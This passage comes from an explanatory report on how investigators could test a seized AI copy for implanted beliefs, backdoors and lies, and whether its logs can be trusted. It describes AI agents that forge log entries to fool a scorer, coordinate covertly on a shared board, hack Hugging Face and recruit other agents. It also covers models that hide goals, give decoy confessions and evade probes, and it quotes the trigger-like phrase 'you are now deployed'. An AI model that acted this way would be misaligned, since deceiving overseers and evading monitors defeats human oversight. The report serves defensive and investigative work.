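An adversary can also hide the trace by mixing ordinary web pages into the training documents. The trace seems to arise because the invented documents all share a subject, and adding one ordinary page for every ten of them reduced it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average scores no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The extra pages also weakened the false belief in one small model, but did so much less in two others. Slocum and colleagues used an equal mixture in their main experiments, and most of the false beliefs they tried to implant still took hold.

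The comparison also fails if the alteration predates the reference copy. For example, if somebody slipped false documents into the developer's original training data, both copies would hold the same false belief, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.

### When there is no reference copy

The police may have no reference copy, perhaps because the developer refuses to supply one or has deleted the right version. A closely related model may be good enough. Minder and colleagues also compared some of their altered models with earlier versions that had not yet been trained to hold conversations. Using these earlier versions made no significant difference to the agent's scores, although they tested only five false facts in two models. If the seized copy descends from a model that anyone can download, the police could try comparing it with that model.

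Without a relative, investigators can still use truth probes, which they train on the copy's own activity as it processes statements they already know to be true or false. The probes may miss the most plausible falsehoods, as they did in Slocum's experiments.

Another possible clue is damage to the model's ability to tell real things from made-up ones. Sutradhar and Roger found such damage after training models on invented documents about a single fact. They gave each model 24 real names and 24 fictional ones, including that of an invented river, and measured how confidently it called each one real. Investigators could run the same test on a seized copy. A poor score would suggest that the model had been damaged, but other kinds of training might have a similar effect.

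### Looking for hidden behaviour

An implanted belief can affect any answer on its subject, but a hidden behaviour may appear only under certain conditions. For example, a copy might answer honestly until somebody asks about one recruit. The police would need to find the condition that triggers the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues held an auditing game to test whether people could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its developers scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With one model and four teams, the game gives only a rough idea of how often such audits would succeed, and people can't repeat it once they know the answer. In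 another game, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They gave each copy of Llama one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

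| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
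| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the agent used the same methods poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where it could prompt the model to continue raw text, it never did.

Having a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal whom it treats differently. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everybody else. The agent testing it rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A copy that lies only to the police might likewise invent users who are police officers.

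Tools that read or changed the models' activations gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. They were sometimes very useful, though. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone but in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in plain language.

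Shifting models towards honesty did the most harm. They often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up the false confessions. The CIA's first polygraph test of Nosenko had a similar flaw, because the way the examiner conducted it could produce signs of guilt.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A live system trying to deceive investigators would presumably choose the harder kind of training.

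These figures don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had hidden behaviour. The police would not know whether their copy had any. If it had none, an agent that always made ten guesses would give them ten wrong theories.

### Scanning for triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, the programme gave research teams batches of models, some with backdoors, and the teams wrote software to identify which ones had them. *Trojan force* (Sawers, March 2026) covers the programme, but the detailed results are in the agency's own report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026).

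Two approaches to finding backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when investigators have similar models for comparison, but a backdoor in a large model changes the weights too little to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that would set off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

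BAIT, a scanner from researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, produced the best result on language models. It looks for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. If somebody has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, whatever the prompt. So BAIT tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether a particular sentence follows with very high probability.

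The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. It scored 0.98 on a measure of how often a scanner rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and five rival methods averaged 0.61. BAIT also got a perfect score on the programme's own test of language models.

These figures come from the team that built BAIT, and the test backdoors suited its method because they produced fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or a turn in the conversation. A copy that gently steered the police away from certain people would produce no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

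Microsoft has built another scanner that tries to get a model to reproduce the examples that taught it the backdoor, then looks for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-sentence backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

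A scanner may also find only phrases that resemble a trigger, rather than the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that turned hostile when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found several similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the hostile behaviour. From such a result, police would know what to investigate in a seized copy, but not what the copy would do.

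Some backdoors may be undetectable by any of these methods. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical test will find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without access to a model's internals missed loyalties that appeared only in narrow circumstances.

### What a clean or a positive result allows investigators to conclude

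A clean result should make the police less suspicious, but how much less depends on what the test would have caught. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or 12%, and passed all the clean ones. Suppose the police think there is a one in five chance that the copy has a backdoor. If the scanner works as well on the copy as it did in the test, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 3%:

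(0.2 × 0.12) ÷ (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.03

But if the live system designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, and the scanner would miss it 90% of the time, the same clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor only to about 18%. The police can therefore rule out careless tampering with much more confidence than skilled tampering. A clean scan of the weights also doesn't show whether somebody has rewritten the notes.

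A positive scan is weaker evidence than it looks. The scanner raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. At that rate, a positive scan would raise the probability of a backdoor from one in five to only about one in two. Reese and colleagues also found that ordinary training can leave models with accidental weaknesses that work much like backdoors, so a scanner may find a real trigger that nobody planted.

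Activation comparison has a similar problem, because ordinary fine-tuning can leave traces too. Minder and colleagues found that broad training, such as teaching a model to hold conversations, left little or no trace, but training for a specialised field left a partial one. A strong trace of a single subject therefore suggests narrow training, but this could be innocent if the developer was making a specialist version of the model. The developer's training records should show whether it was.

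The live system might also have trained itself on its own records to remember its recruits without notes. The comparison would then show a strong trace of payments to engineers, much as it would if somebody had invented the payments. If the police took that trace as proof of a forgery, they might let twenty real recruits go. A live system that expected this mistake could even put such traces into its ordinary backups so that the police would distrust any genuine copy they found.

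## What can be learned by questioning the copy?

Questioning a seized copy and its duplicates can help the police find out whether the copy is making up its answers, and sometimes whether it is lying. Questioning helps much less in finding out whether the copy's beliefs are true.

### Resets, rewording and duplicates

Police can reset a copy between questions, so that, unlike a human source, it can't repeat an earlier answer from memory or learn from earlier questions what they already know. They can then ask about the same meeting in another language or as a multiple-choice question. If the copy's answer changes with the wording, it is probably guessing. A consistent answer may come from its notes, its training or an instruction about what to say.

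The police can also tell one duplicate that a recruit has confessed, tell another that he is dead, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three who paid him. A copy that is reporting a record should give the same answer each time. If only the second duplicate blames the recruit for everything, the copy is adapting its story to what it thinks the police can check. But models often go along with whatever a questioner seems to believe, so the police should first run the same test on a harmless fact they already know.

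*Lying to Win* (2026) uses cloned conversations to catch a model contradicting itself. A model answered questions about a hidden object until only three to five possibilities remained. The researchers then cloned the conversation and asked each clone about a different possibility. An honest model should say yes in exactly one clone. If every clone said no, the model had denied every possibility that its earlier answers allowed.

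Suppose the copy has said that one of four recruits holds a spare password. The police clone the conversation four times and ask each duplicate about a different recruit. If all four say no, at least one of the copy's statements is false. A duplicate can't see what the others have said, whereas a human liar could remember whom he had already cleared. The method doesn't show why the statement was false, since a model that never had a definite answer could also deny all four. It won't catch a copy that decided beforehand which recruit to blame.

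### Why matching answers don't add up

Suppose ten people who have never met all name the same engineer as a recruit, and each is three times as likely to name her if she is guilty as if she is innocent. Together, their statements are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent. Ten duplicates that read her name in the same file count as one source, so their agreement is only three times as likely if she is guilty.

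A model can also repeat the same wrong answer when nobody has tampered with it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between agreement among a model's repeated answers and the correctness of the majority answer. It was positive in all twelve comparisons but never above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because it comes from students' own runs, which did not record the exact model version. The same paper found that letting a model reason before answering makes its errors more consistent, so a copy that reasons first may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

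*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why separate runs of a model agree on a wrong answer. The model may tend to prefer one particular wrong answer to the question, or the runs may go wrong together for some further reason. A forged line in the notes would cause the first kind of agreement, by leading every duplicate to prefer the same wrong name.

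Agreement among duplicates helps rule out random invention. If the police remove the notes and a thousand duplicates give 600 different names, the copy is making them up. If the duplicates all still give the same twenty names, those names are probably in the weights or the instructions, though they could still be false.

### How lie detectors for models work

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that interrogating people works, to the extent that it does, because liars are more likely to feel stress, which an interrogator can measure or exploit. A model may have no equivalent of stress. The paper also predicts that simpler kinds of deception will each use a different mechanism inside the model, in which case there would be no general sign of lying to look for.

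In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors. They counted a statement as a lie if it was false and the model believed it was false. The detectors worked as follows:

- A reasoning judge is a second model that reads the whole conversation, including any reasoning the first model wrote before answering, and rates how sure it is that the first model lied.
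- A statement probe reads the model's internal activity while it makes the statement. The researchers train it on examples in which they told the model to be honest or to deceive.
- A follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads its internal activity at the word "yes" or "no". The answer itself doesn't matter.
- An unrelated-questions test asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the statement. It looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no, which may differ after a lie.

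To test a lie detector, researchers have to know what the model believes. In the first experiment, Cooney and colleagues used general knowledge questions that each model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then gave it a reason to lie about them. They tested 31 models and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for five of the models were:

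| Model | Number of weights | Reasoning judge | Statement probe | Follow-up probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

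Each detector tended to do better on more capable models, but size alone predicted performance poorly. Both probes worked better on the 27-billion-weight model than on the trillion-weight one. The judge performed close to chance on Llama, probably because that model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

The second experiment is closer to the police's problem. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. Some deliberately got maths questions wrong, but only in English. Others believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

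The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model used the expected gender in 60% of such tasks, and those built on a newer one did so in 78%. The models that failed at maths planned their mistakes on 94% of new maths questions.

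On these trained liars, the typical score fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the statement probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. If a detector with a score of 0.65 made both kinds of error equally often, it would flag 65% of lies and 35% of honest answers, so a flag would be less than twice as likely after a lie as after an honest answer. The reasoning judge still scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected conversations in which the model's reasoning revealed its deception. A copy that kept signs of deception out of its reasoning could defeat this judge.

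In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results in a similar setting. They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations and used a design that reads many layers and words together. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal. One was lying, and the other was telling the truth because it had a different goal. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so nothing in the text showed which model was lying. Their best probe flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones, so a flag was about 31 times as likely after a lie as after an honest denial.

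That figure may not hold for a seized copy, because it comes from one pair of models and most of the training conversations were artificial. If it did hold, a lie detector would be strong evidence. Reported figures in this field can also turn out lower when checked. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error in an earlier probe, the share of lies it caught fell from 96% to 73%. They also did not train their models to evade the detectors, as a live system might do before planting a copy.

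### When an innocent model confesses

Some models readily confess to things they haven't done. People seldom do this, which is why an admission can seem more reliable than a probe reading. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no audit questions to an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B that nobody had trained to hide anything. It falsely confessed on four. For instance, it answered that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose, but it answered no when asked whether it had a *secret* objective.

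One version secretly aimed to exploit flaws in its scoring, as the model in the 2025 auditing game did. Asked the same questions, it admitted to a hidden objective but denied having been trained to exploit those flaws. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. An investigator who relied on its answers would have been right that it had a hidden objective but wrong about what it was.

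Some models falsely confess much more often than others. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed three times and a smaller Llama six times, while three models from other companies never did. On questions about four other hidden behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

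Suppose the police ask an innocent copy ten such questions and treat any admission as proof of guilt. If the copy has a 20% chance of falsely confessing on each question, independently of the others, the chance of at least one confession is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even if the chance per question is only 2.5%, the chance of at least one confession is about 22%. The CIA's hostile interrogation of Nosenko also aimed to get a confession, and he might have given one if he had been as suggestible as Llama.

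A better approach is to ask the reference copy the same questions. If it confesses just as often, the seized copy's confession has no value as evidence. The police can also mix in questions about crimes they have invented. If the seized copy admits to one of these, such as bribing an official who doesn't exist, its other admissions are unreliable too.

### Training a duplicate to confess

If a copy knows the truth and won't tell it, the police could train a duplicate to be more forthcoming. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the model gave the right answer and confirmed it when asked. In the other, it gave a wrong answer and admitted it was wrong. None of the examples mentioned secret goals.

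They then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. For example, while booking flights for a conference, it had to favour American Airlines even though its flights cost far more. Afterwards the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one of which admitted to a secret objective, then to complete the sentence "My secret objective is", and then to give details. Starting with an open question led to more denials.

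When the researchers asked directly, the trained model nearly always admitted to its hidden objective, while the untrained model never did. When it had no hidden objective, the trained model confessed to one in at most 1% of cases. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of objectives detected with the share of confessions that were true. By questioning the trained model, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model.

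Li and colleagues also tested a fallback cover story. A spy caught with hidden cash may admit to smuggling, because confessing to a lesser offence explains the cash and may end the questioning. The researchers gave the model an innocent "decoy" objective to confess if it let slip that it was hiding something. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed as much of the true objective as before, and it mentioned the decoy in only 10% to 32% of interrogations.

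Decoys worked much better against another method, in which the researchers wrote the beginning of a confession and let Claude Sonnet 4 finish it. This method recovered every detail when there was no decoy. Adding one reduced the share of true details by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks, and the model gave the decoy in nearly every interrogation. The police could easily stop questioning too soon if a copy "breaks" and admits to hiding a stolen bank account when it is really hiding the names of its recruits.

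Such training also changes the evidence. The trained model gave wrong answers to 39% of new factual questions, because the training had taught it to make mistakes. It also became less obedient: when a user's request conflicted with its standing instructions, it followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its new openness may therefore have been disobedience. The police should keep the original untouched and train only a duplicate. They should also leave the facts of the case out of the training, because the duplicate might otherwise learn the names from it.

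In a variation of this test, Li and colleagues had the trained duplicate answer questions about tasks that the untouched model had carried out. The detection score fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, but the duplicate no longer resisted decoys. Another weakness for the police is that all the hidden objectives were in the model's instructions. A model may be less able to describe an objective it acquired in training.

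Another way to protect the original is to put the training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that investigators can attach and remove. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses an adapter to hold an honest persona. The persona is switched off while the main model works, so it cannot affect the main model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, so that it would make other versions describe their own behaviours. On the AuditBench models with hidden behaviours, an AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method they compared.

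The adapter's reports were incomplete, however. On a model with 52 related behaviours that all served one hidden aim, it brought out 16 of the behaviours but never the aim. It also produced false confessions, especially when the researchers attached it to the original model, which then described behaviours it did not have. On two models that underperformed on purpose, 33% of answers mentioned something of the kind, only about twice the 16% from similar models that did not underperform on purpose.

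### A copy that knows it is being examined

A model can often tell a test from ordinary work, and a copy that does so may behave better than usual or stick to its cover story. Developers usually check for this by seeing whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why silence is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one, citing results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 brought it up unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

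Asking the copy during the interview whether it suspects a test may itself make it suspect one. Asking afterwards shows what it thinks then, which may not be what it thought while answering.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it had silently recognised a test. They trained the model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of tool on the model's activity before the sign appeared, and used the sign to check the results. The best version of each of the three kinds had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. On one of the four sets of prompts, all three scored close to 0.5.

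The experiment used a single model, which responded mainly to obvious features of a test, such as multiple-choice questions. It rarely produced the sign in tasks that used tools, even when the researchers told it it was being tested. A model that recognised a police interview from subtler clues might be harder to detect.

The model's answers depended heavily on what the researchers told it. On one set of general knowledge questions, it produced the sign in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% after they told it that it was not being evaluated. On a set of harmful requests, telling it that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5% to 94%. The police could therefore tell one duplicate that they have seized it and let another believe it is still at work, with a message from an apparent recruit waiting for a reply. If the first calls the twenty people customers and the second sends them instructions,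 the second is more likely to be showing its usual behaviour.

A genuine copy of a hostile system has good reason to behave differently in front of the police, so such a difference would not show that the copy is a plant.

### An honest answer can still be false

All these methods test, at best, whether the copy believes what it says, so an unwitting plant passes them. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found something similar with small models. Probes caught a hostile model more than 95% of the time when it knew it was being hostile, but almost never when it behaved the same way and believed its hostility was right.

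Suppose that the day before the raid, somebody replaced a recruit's name in the notes with an innocent engineer's. The police ask the copy whether it paid her in June, and it says yes. A thousand duplicates agree. A duplicate with confession training gives the same answer and admits to no hidden objective. The probe correctly finds no sign of a lie, because the copy has read the entry and believes it.

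Before the test, say the police thought there was an 80% chance that the copy was genuine, a 10% chance that it was a plant and knew it, and a 10% chance that it was an unwitting plant. Assume that a genuine copy would answer honestly, and that the probe works as well as it did for Hollinsworth and colleagues, passing 97% of honest answers and 6% of lies. After a pass, the chance that the copy is a plant is

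(0.1 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.97) ÷ (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.97) ≈ 0.12

The chance that the copy is a plant has dropped from 20% to 12%, but only because the police have nearly ruled out a knowing plant. The chance of an unwitting plant has risen slightly, from 10% to 11%, and running the probe on more duplicates would not lower it.

The detector can do more harm if the copy, out of loyalty to the live system, tries to protect the engineer by denying that it has heard of her. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a statement a model believes to be false can be true. The detector would correctly flag the denial as a lie even if it were true, and the police might then arrest an innocent woman.

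## Can the logs and messages found with the copy be trusted?

Logs and messages from a seized server can be good evidence, but mainly where the police can check them against records that the AI system could not access. The best public test of such logs is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. AI agents falsified some of their own logs during the attack, and outside researchers had to work out how much of the rest was reliable.

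### The incident and its records

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

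METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent read, reasoned and did, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions with METR. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

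The agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Although OpenAI ran no such check, this belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their records. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contain entries with a false command or result. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

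As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not alter their written reasoning, although it often openly described what they were doing. A system preparing a server for the police to find would be trying to fool people from the start, so its false records would probably be harder to detect.

### Checking for missing records

METR needed to know whether it had the transcripts of all the agents that used the board. It picked 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

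The search found the exact action for 93 messages. The report's text says the search linked six more to an agent without finding the action, but its table lists seven, which would make 101 messages in all. In three of these cases, the transcript stopped before the agent sent the message. In two others, a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased the record of the period when it wrote the message. One message remained untraced.

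METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 messages supports these figures only roughly. One message was untraced, so agents missing from the collection could plausibly have written up to about 5% of the total. Since 93 messages matched exactly, the transcripts' true coverage could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate put the activity erased by the resets at 3% to 4%.

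An earlier version of this check exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR could find the writers of only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face in its sample. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The police should be similarly careful with any logs that someone else has selected for them.

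Tracing messages to transcripts can't reveal messages deleted from the board, because they won't be in the sample. An agent that avoided the board would be missing from both collections. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It could not rule out that one had, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it.

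A planted server could also pass this test. Whoever prepared it could write the messages and a matching log entry for each one, so the records would agree with one another and still be false.

### Checking the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date. For an action between two clock readings, the estimate was

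time = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (steps since t₁ ÷ steps between t₁ and t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two readings. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 and, 40 steps later, that it was 14:20, METR would place the tenth step at 14:05.

METR tested the method by hiding one reading at a time and estimating it from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden reading, and 99.8% were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because clock readings tend to come in clusters. Where there were few readings, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

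METR then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were clock readings, which were correct to within seconds. The other ten were actions between those readings, and their estimated times were correct to within minutes. This is encouraging, but if a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would still miss the problem about one time in 18.

A few exact times from an outside record would be better evidence about a seized server than thousands of comparisons within its own logs. The 139,000 trials compared clock readings in the agents' transcripts with one another, and a system that invented a whole log could easily make the times in it agree.

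### Could larger falsifications have escaped notice?

METR accepts that a transcript might not show sufficiently skilful tampering. It doubts that this happened, because erasing all the evidence is far harder than running the crude tests it found. Agents that managed this would probably have made attempts of intermediate severity first, and METR found none.

This argument is reasonable for the July agents. They worked in a hurry and posted their advances on the board for others to try, so METR could follow their progress over several days. An agent also had to take preparatory steps to make a false entry, and those steps stayed visible in its transcript.

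But the absence of intermediate cases is good evidence only if METR's searches would have found them. An earlier search for deception missed the false entries, which METR discovered during follow-up work. The later search that found the 96 transcripts missed several other cases, including one by the agent that had set up the board. Resets also erase recent activity, so an agent that used one to hide evidence might have left no sign of it.

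Suppose large-scale tampering would have left ten intermediate cases. If the search had a 30% chance of finding each one, it would miss all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so finding none would be strong evidence against large-scale tampering. If the chance was only 5%, it would miss all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so finding none would be only very weak evidence. These figures assume that the search misses each case independently, but agents sharing a method would probably hide their tampering in similar ways.

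Investigators can measure how well their search detects false entries by adding some of their own, both obvious and subtle, to a duplicate of the logs and counting how many the search finds.

The argument is much weaker for a seized server, because the live system could practise on other machines and leave only the finished version for the police. The July agents edited logs within their reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. A seized server may contain only logs that the system could edit.

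### Who wrote the messages?

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent reported accidentally impersonating another, and agents began to sign important messages with secret keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the matching public keys, and they had signed 429 messages.

A signature shows that whoever holds the key approved the message. But the only link between a key and a particular agent was that agent's own first claim to the name. METR could establish that names usually belonged to a single agent only because it had the transcripts as well.

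If the police find signed messages from a supposed recruit, they should check whether the recruit's secret key is also on the server. If it is, the system could have written both sides of the correspondence.

### Analysts related to the suspect

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only a million each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. So METR gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

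These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the case, and that analyst suggested the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

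The analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not catch any of them lying, but could not rule out that they had lied or been deliberately misleading. It worried that reading the transcripts might have made the analysts more likely to think of colluding with other agents.

A biased analyst could do the most harm in METR's search for larger falsifications. When an analyst traces a message to a particular action, a person can check the transcript, but there is nothing specific to check when it reports that it found no serious tampering.

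The police should check the logs and messages with models from a different developer than the suspect's. If two analysts each miss 30% of the false entries and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%, but two agents running on the same model might miss nearly the same 30%. People should also read random samples, because an unrelated model can still be wrong and the logs could contain instructions aimed at any model that reads them.

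### The model METR could not question

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a different model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model" and METR shortens to HPIM. OpenAI said HPIM was a research model that it did not intend for production. METR could not query HPIM, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". GPT-5.6 Sol was not restricted and is publicly available.

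METR therefore could not restart an HPIM agent just before its first false entry and ask what it was trying to do. It also could not change the circumstances to see whether the agent would still falsify its records, or use a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. METR had to rely on transcripts and messages for the model behind most of the attack.

Locking away a model that has broken into another company is a sensible precaution, and encrypted weights can still be used if somebody keeps the key. But investigators who want to question a seized copy need a safe way to run it, such as on an isolated machine.

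### When an agent's records count against it

To get information for the group, some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or make their tasks impossible to complete. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little computing budget left and sometimes pressing them hard. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that the results would "save hundreds". The agent's reasoning suggests that it agreed, but METR did not establish whether it went ahead.

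Many volunteers sacrificed less than it seems, because they thought the flag already in their transcripts meant they could no longer pass. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behaviour.

The police should be careful about trusting a log on a seized server just because it harms the agent that wrote it. Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who made it, because people seldom tell lies that damage themselves. But an agent may write a false log that exposes its own crimes or hiding place if it is willing to accept the loss to protect the live system.

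### Preserving the evidence

Some evidence disappeared before METR's investigation began. On 6 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the software store, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh installation, which erased every message on an earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

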